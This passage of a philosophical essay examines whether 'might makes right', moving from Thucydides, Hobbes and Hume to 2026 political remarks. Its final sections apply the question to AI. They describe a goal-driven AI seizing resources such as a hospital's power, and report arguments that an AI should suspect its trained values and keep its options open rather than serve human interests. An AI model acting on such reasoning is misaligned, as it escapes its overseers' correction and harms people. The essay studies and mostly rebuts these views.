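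The Melian dialogue also looks like a Platonic dialogue in form. Anastasopoulos cites Daniel Boyarin's observation that the envoys, like Socrates, begin by ruling out long speeches, so that each side has to answer point by point. Anastasopoulos adds that Plato cannot have influenced Thucydides, and that tragedy is a more likely model for the scene.

These parallels do not prove that Plato had read Thucydides. Pericles gave a real funeral speech that many Athenians remembered, and anyone who had lived through the war could have noticed how partisans misuse words. Plato was about eleven when Athens took Melos, and could have learned of it without reading Thucydides. Callicles never mentions Melos, though it would have been a far better example of the strong taking from the weak than the two failed Persian invasions he cites. This suggests that Plato did not write the speech as a reply to the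 Athenian envoys, but he may have left Melos out because he set the dialogue at an uncertain date.

Anderson offers the simpler explanation, that both men drew on one long debate. He argues that the *Republic* is less original than philosophers often assume, and that nobody can fully understand it without knowing the fifth-century arguments about whether justice is worth having. He discusses the envoys alongside Antiphon and the Sisyphus fragment as part of the challenge to justice that Plato inherited. On this view, Plato could answer the envoys' ideas without having read their words. That seems the safer conclusion, although he may have read them.

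The envoys' argument is sophistic more in its manner than in its content, which any Athenian with experience of the empire could have supplied. The ancient biographer Marcellinus says that Thucydides studied under Antiphon, presumably the politician, and imitated Gorgias' antitheses and Prodicus' exact choice of words. The envoys also claim only to believe, not to know, what they say about the gods, which recalls Protagoras' doubts. But they blur the sophists' contrast between law and nature instead of using it. The idea that the strong do as they like is at least as old as Hesiod's hawk, and Anastasopoulos traces the envoys' policy to the speeches of Pericles, who was addressing voters.

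### "Iron laws" in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Two days later, Jake Tapper asked Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, who was running Venezuela (CNN, *The Lead with Jake Tapper*, 2026). Miller answered that by definition the United States was, because American forces surrounded Venezuela and controlled its trade. He said that people could talk about international niceties, but that force, strength and power govern the real world. He called these "the iron laws of the world that have existed since the beginning of time".

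Axios' *Miller says no one would stop U.S. from seizing Greenland* (2026) reports the same words and confirms that Miller was talking about Venezuela. Blunt's *Unrealistic* (2026) links them to Greenland, which President Donald Trump wanted the United States to acquire from Denmark, but Tapper had not yet asked about Greenland when Miller said them.

By itself, the remark belongs in the envoys' row of the table. Miller describes how the world works and infers who is in charge. He says the world has always worked this way, as the envoys said of their own law. He did not say that Venezuela would wrong the United States by resisting. One can accept his description without approving of what it describes. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) grants that Miller was right about most of human history.

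When Tapper turned to Greenland, Miller no longer appealed only to force. He said that nobody would fight the United States over the island, much as the envoys had said that Sparta would not come, but he also asked "by what right" Denmark controlled it. If force is the only law, the question is pointless, because Denmark needs no right and nobody can complain if it lacks one. The question also has an answer in ordinary law. Ciobanu and Dazio (2026), in *Stephen Miller doubles down on Trump's desire for Greenland*, note that the United States recognised Denmark's right to the whole of Greenland early in the twentieth century, and that a 2009 law recognised the Greenlanders' right to independence. The leaders of Denmark and six other European countries replied that Greenland "belongs to its people".

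Miller went further on Sean Hannity's programme. According to The Daily Beast's *Stephen Miller Invents New Law to Justify Trump’s Obsession*, he claimed that under "the law" countries are not entitled to territory that they cannot defend. That is close to Callicles' view that the possessions of the weak belong by right to the strong, but it covers only the loss of title by the weak. If Denmark has no title to Greenland, it does not follow that the United States has one. To support the American claim, Miller told CNN that the United States is the power of NATO and would secure the Arctic for the alliance. Athenian speakers at Sparta had defended their empire in the same way, by citing their services against Persia. An argument from service relies on something other than strength, and other people can ask whether the service is real and whether they want it.

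A more recent slogan is closer to the opening of the Melian dialogue. Beauchamp (2026), in *Might makes wrong*, reports that in November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, dismissed the authority of the International Criminal Court with the words "stop quoting laws to men with swords". The line comes from the Roman general Pompey, who said it when the Sicilian city of Messana cited an old Roman law against him. Pompey claimed no right for the men with swords and only told other people to drop the subject. Beauchamp recalls that Pompey later lost a civil war to Julius Caesar and fled to Egypt, where he expected the king to help him because of an old debt. The king's men stabbed him as he left his boat. The Melians gave the Athenians much the same warning, and it is a good one for anybody who might some day need help.

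## Would reason lead an agent with nothing to fear to accept the doctrine?

The Melians warned Athens that it might one day need mercy. An agent who will never need anything from anyone can ignore that warning. Modern philosophers usually treat prudence for such an agent as a calculation of gains against risks.

Suppose a man gains 10 by doing wrong and loses 100 if other people punish him. If the chance of punishment is p, his expected gain is 10 − 100p, which is positive whenever p is below 10 per cent. Glaucon's ring reduces the chance of punishment to zero. Invulnerability instead reduces the loss to zero, so the man gains 10 even if the whole city watches him. Many powerful people are somewhere in between. If a rich man's lawyers can reduce the loss to 20, others must punish him at least half the time to remove his expected gain. If they can reduce it below 10, even certain punishment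 will not deter him.

Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote about Hobbes, used the term "reconciliation project" for the attempt to show that morality is compatible with prudence. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, reports that Kavka believed most philosophers of his time thought the project was doomed.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides before writing his own political philosophy, thought he could show that justice accords with reason. In "Of Other Laws of Nature", the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines injustice as breaking a covenant, an agreement that binds people to do something later. He then imagines a "Foole" who says there is no God and no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking them is called injustice, but he asks whether breaking them might sometimes be reasonable, above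 all when the reward would let a man ignore "the power of other men". His examples include an heir who kills his father to get the throne, and Jupiter, who overthrew his father, Saturn, though the pagans believed that Jupiter punished injustice.

Hobbes replies as follows.

1. We should judge an action by what the agent could foresee, not by a lucky result.
2. Where no common power protects people, nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or cleverness. He needs allies.
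3. A man who breaks his covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him.
4. Allies will accept or keep such a man only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on their mistakes.
5. So it is against reason for him to break his covenant.

Hobbes adds that a usurper cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does succeed, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

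The third step is doubtful, because a man who cheats in secret declares nothing. The second step matters more here. Hobbes had defended it two chapters earlier in *Leviathan*, saying that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by secret plotting or by joining with others. The anonymous author had relied on much the same premise against the man of adamant. The premise is true of human beings, who all have to sleep. But the Foole asked about a man who could ignore everyone else's power, and Hobbes answers only that nobody can expect to become such a man. That is good advice for an impatient heir, but it doesn't apply to someone who already has such power.

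Hobbes' argument for equality has the same limit. He holds that people who make peace should not keep any right they would deny to others, and says the Greeks called breaking this rule *pleonexia*. He argues that even if nature had made men unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, but an agent that does not need peace can refuse those terms.

### The sensible knave

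In the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a cleverer doubter than the Foole. This "sensible knave" agrees that society needs rules of property and that honesty is usually the best policy, but he sees that a single theft may add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much damage. So he follows the general rule and profits from the exceptions.

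Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. He still replies that honest people hate treachery too much to commit it for money, and that they need a clear conscience to be happy. He adds that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation often meet a temptation too large to resist, and lose their reputation for good. Even the knave who is never caught, he argues, has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws", though the pleasures of conversation, study and health cost almost nothing.

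As a man grows more powerful, he needs other people's trust less, so losing his reputation matters less. His wish for a clear conscience need not weaken in the same way, since a king can feel remorse as easily as a shopkeeper. But that wish gives a reason for honesty only to someone who already dislikes cheating. Hume concedes that a man who feels no such reluctance has lost "a considerable motive to virtue".

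Hume goes further in *Of Justice*, an earlier section of the same book. He imagines a species of rational creatures among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property against us. The envoys at Melos had likewise said that justice is in question only between equals in power. Hume also imagines beings who can each survive and reproduce without any help, and says they would be incapable of justice because they would have no use for it.

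On this account, an agent with nothing to fear is outside justice rather than unjust. Hume explains well why such an agent would gain nothing from the rules of property, but not why the weak should lose their claims. A dishonest guardian wrongs an orphan when he takes her inheritance, even though she too cannot make him feel her resentment. Hume also notices how easily the strong exaggerate their advantage. Europeans, he writes, were tempted by their superiority over American Indians "to imagine" themselves in this position, and to throw off the restraints of justice and humanity.

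### Agreements with people one can do without

David Gauthier tried to repair Hobbes' argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He accepts the economist's assumption that a rational person tries to get as much as possible of whatever he prefers, but argues that such a person should accept moral constraints. His starting point is that when each person directly pursues his own interest, everyone often ends up worse off than they need to be.

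Take two traders who have agreed to exchange goods. If both keep the agreement, each gains 3, and if both break it, each gains 1. If only one breaks it, he gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each trader gains 1 more by breaking the agreement, so two traders who reason this way both break it and gain 1 each when they could have gained 3.

Gauthier recommends becoming a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps agreements with people he expects to keep theirs. This benefits him only if others can tell what sort of person he is. Suppose that constrained maximisers always recognise one another and gain 3 each when they deal with one another, and that they recognise a cheat with probability r. The cheat gains 1 when they detect him and 4 when they do not, an average of 4 − 3r. Honesty therefore brings the larger gain once people can detect cheats more than a third of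 the time. A man who only pretends to be honest runs the same risk of detection, so he has reason to become honest.

This improves on Hobbes because it gives a man a reason to keep even an agreement he could safely break, provided that people could have guessed in advance that he would break it. But the argument depends on his wanting them to trade with him. Someone who can seize the other trader's goods has no need to look trustworthy. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to contribute. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, thinks that theories of this kind can cover more beings than Gauthier suggested, and can require decent treatment even for many animals. The parties to an agreement might well insist on protecting the weak, but their insistence gives no reason to comply to an agent that does not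 need their agreement.

Vanderschraaf examines the same problem over a long series of exchanges, in which people refuse to cooperate with anyone who has cheated before. In a simple version, each exchange is worth b to a man, and cheating brings him an extra g once, after which nobody will deal with him again. Over m exchanges he gets mb if he is always honest, and b + g if he cheats at the first one. He therefore does better by cheating when g is greater than (m − 1)b. With 11 exchanges and an extra gain of 4, a man who values each exchange at 1 gives up 10 to get 4, which is foolish. If he values each at only 0.4, he breaks even. If he needs nothing from anyone, b is zero, and he gets the 4 without giving up anything.

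Even for ordinary people, this threat depends on others knowing who has cheated. Vanderschraaf found that if people rely on gossip alone, a cheat who accuses his victims of cheating can do better than honest people. He then gives the Foole Glaucon's ring, which makes its owner invisible, and looks for any remaining reason to be just. One is that the ring may stop working, and people might never forgive him for using it. Another is that victims who cannot identify the thief may stop trusting anybody, until the cooperation he lives on collapses. Vanderschraaf considers both replies inconclusive, since the Foole has no particular reason to expect people to be so unforgiving. Both also assume that he lives on what other people produce and that they could hurt him if they found him, since, as Vanderschraaf points out, the ring does not make him invulnerable.

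An agent may also be wrong to think that it has nothing to fear. If it would lose 10,000 from punishment instead of 100, a wrong that gains it 10 is imprudent unless the chance of punishment is below one in a thousand. Few conquerors, and certainly not Xerxes, have known their prospects that precisely. This warning is the best prudential advice anyone can give the very strong, but it too loses force as evidence of their safety accumulates.

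### Why the strong have no use for a right

Suppose an agent knows that nobody can hurt it and that it needs nobody's help. None of these arguments gives it a reason to be just, but lacking such a reason doesn't give it a reason to believe that might makes right. That doctrine implies that the weak would wrong the agent by resisting, and the agent's calculation of what it has to fear or gain has no bearing on what the weak owe anybody. The belief wouldn't even be useful to the agent, because rulers claim a right to rule when they want people to obey without constant force, and this agent can force everyone without effort or risk.

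Hobbes seems to disagree. Later in *Leviathan* he writes that all men naturally have a right to everything, including a right to rule one another. They give it up because none of them is strong enough to use it, and a man of irresistible power would have had no reason to do so. This is weaker than the normative claim, though it sounds similar, because a right in Hobbes' natural condition is only a freedom from obligation. Everybody else has the same right, so the weak do no wrong if they fight back. Callicles wanted more than this, since he thought that Geryon's cattle already belonged to Heracles.

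### What the calculation takes for granted

The sum of 10 − 100p also applies only if the agent counts what it takes as a gain. Thrasymachus assumed that wealth and power are gains, but an agent can be strong and good at calculating without wanting either. An agent that could take a city may prefer to spend its time studying insects.

Hume argues more generally that self-love depends on some earlier desire, because nothing can please a man who does not already want something. A miser spends his income on satisfying his avarice, much as another man spends his on wine. Hume therefore finds it hard to see why someone who spends his on a generous act loses more than they do, since even the most selfish man can only satisfy some desire or other. If he is right, anyone who wants another person to be well gains something by helping her, because doing so satisfies that desire.

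Hume then asks what desires a man would choose if he had full power to shape his own character. He thinks the man would choose to be kind. Every desire brings satisfaction when it succeeds, but kindness is also pleasant in itself, whether or not it succeeds. It leaves agreeable memories and the goodwill of others, while people resent success in the pursuit of money or power. An invulnerable agent has less use for goodwill, but the other advantages do not depend on being vulnerable. But a man who now wants only to rule will judge the choice by that desire, and he may see no attraction in becoming someone who no longer cares about ruling. Hume himself observes that people fall short of their duties because they do not feel generous, rather than because they don't want to be.

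The calculation also treats one party's gain as another's loss. That is true of a throne, but less true of many things people fight over. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a world where nature supplies everything anyone could want. Nobody there would bother with property, because a man whose coat or dinner disappeared could get another. Hume uses the example to show that justice would be useless without scarcity, but it also implies that theft would be useless. An agent powerful enough to make whatever it wants has less reason to rob than a hungry man has, unless it wants something scarce, such as land, or something only other people can give, such as their submission.

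### Whether intelligence brings its own ends

Plato would say that an agent that understood the good would not want others to submit to it. He thought that knowledge changes what people want, as it does for the philosopher, who wants learning rather than money. On this view, a strong agent that still wants to conquer has made a mistake. The underlying question is whether practical reason is only the intelligent pursuit of self-interest or also responds to other kinds of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this question already in Socrates' dispute with Thrasymachus over ruling as a craft.

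Hume is the best-known defender of a different view, that reason alone cannot give us our aims. A man can learn by reasoning that the bridge is out or that his plan will fail, but neither fact matters to him unless he desires something. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume opposes philosophers who hold that right and wrong are the same for every rational being and bind even "the Deity himself". God is the clearest case of an agent with nothing to fear. Those philosophers think his power makes no difference, since he can see what is right as well as anyone. On Hume's view, God's aims would depend on his desires.

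In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence (AI). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A very capable machine might want to cure diseases, rule the world, or count grains of sand, and its intelligence alone would not make it either tyrannical or just.

Bostrom also argued that agents with very different goals would often have the same reasons to acquire resources and to stop others from interfering. The machine that counts sand can count faster with more computers, and to run them it takes electricity that a town is using for its hospital. It has no wish to dominate and no theory about what is just by nature. So we should be less reassured that an agent can be intelligent without being ambitious. A goal with no natural limit can make power attractive even to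 an agent that has never valued power for its own sake, though a limited goal, or one that includes the welfare of the people in the hospital, need not do so.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that reason is limited to finding means. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the usual case for extreme danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine would need general intelligence to become powerful enough to pose that danger, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only if intelligence means skill at reaching fixed goals. People also use their intelligence to ask whether their goals are worth having, and a machine with general intelligence could presumably do the same.

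This is a fair objection to the idea of a brilliant machine that could never question its goal of counting sand, but it doesn't show what the machine would conclude if it did question that goal. People usually judge one goal by their others, as when a man gives up drinking because he wants to see his children grow up. A machine with only one goal would have nothing else to judge it by, unless there is a standard that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover.

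*Dialogue*, an online debate about whether goodness is something people or machines could discover, includes the thesis that neither has discovered it yet. It proposes, as a test, that a true account of goodness should let us answer questions such as what an entity with power over all others ought to do. The thesis holds that our moral judgement is reliable only close to ordinary experience, and nobody has experience of being such an entity.

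Plato and Hume would still disagree after such a discovery. Plato thought that anyone who really knows the good will pursue it. Hume would think an agent could read the proof, find no mistake in it, and go on counting sand. Human history does not settle the matter, since some very intelligent people have been kind and others cruel, and Plato could always say that the cruel ones did not really know the good.

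### Thrasymachus' question for an AI

In 2026 a philosopher applied Thrasymachus' challenge to AI systems much more capable than today's, in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety. The argument is as follows.

1. An AI system can find direct evidence that people deliberately trained its values into it.
2. Those people have interests of their own, which the values serve.
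3. The system may therefore suspect that it has these values only because they benefit someone else, as Thrasymachus said of just men.
4. Developers could train it to affirm morality without a reason, but it could notice that this disposition also benefits them.
5. So it needs a reason to be moral that does not already assume morality. Human beings can point to punishment and reputation, but a very powerful AI may have no cause to care about either.

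The philosopher reports that Claude 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, came close to the fourth step itself. When asked for a rational justification of its values, it endorsed them but added that training might have made it inclined to accept whatever training produced, a possibility it called "the docility problem".

The essay proposes a Platonic remedy. Developers should train an AI so that, by its own assessment, it fares well only if it is moral. Self-interest would then support morality, as Socrates said it does for the rulers of his city. The AI need not really have any welfare, as long as it judges that it does. The philosopher expects such an AI to approve of its own nature on reflection, even when it knows who made it and why.

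One reader objected that an agent that simply cares about others needs no further reason. In this reader's version of the ancient scene, Glaucon tells Thrasymachus that he cares about kindness and about people being free and not suffering. When Thrasymachus asks why, Glaucon shrugs and says he just does. The philosopher answered that desires can conflict. A man down to his last $100 may want both to give it to charity and to spend it on a good dinner, and he needs some way to decide.

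The conflict is real, but that does not show that self-interest should settle it. If the man cares more about the charity, he can give the money away and eat at home, and by Hume's reasoning he will have spent it on what he wanted most. He need not justify his choice further unless Thrasymachus can first explain why wanting a dinner needs less justification.

Another reader doubted that the remedy would last. An AI that is good enough at philosophy will probably move towards the correct view of its own welfare, which nobody knows, and it might conclude that being moral is not good for it. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the broader worry that such a system should be uncertain about morality and keep its own options open instead of blindly serving human interests. A commenter there suggested that one system could do philosophical research without any sense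 of itself as an agent, while others used the results on behalf of people.

The doubt about welfare is the more serious objection to the essay, because the remedy makes decent conduct depend on a theory that the agent may later reject. Plato's defence of justice has the same weakness. If a ruler refrains from murder only because he thinks it would damage his soul, a good argument to the contrary would put everyone near him in danger. An agent that also cares about other people would still have a reason to spare them.

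Thrasymachus' challenge is also less damaging to an AI's concern for others than the essay suggests. Parents teach their children honesty partly because they want to be able to trust them, and that doesn't make honesty a worse value. If an AI should suspect a value because the people who instilled it stood to benefit, it should also suspect its concern for its own welfare, since that would come from the same training. When Thrasymachus told a just man to stop serving others and look after himself, he could appeal to the man's existing desire for wealth and power. An AI that rejected every value its makers gave it would have no self-interest left to appeal to.
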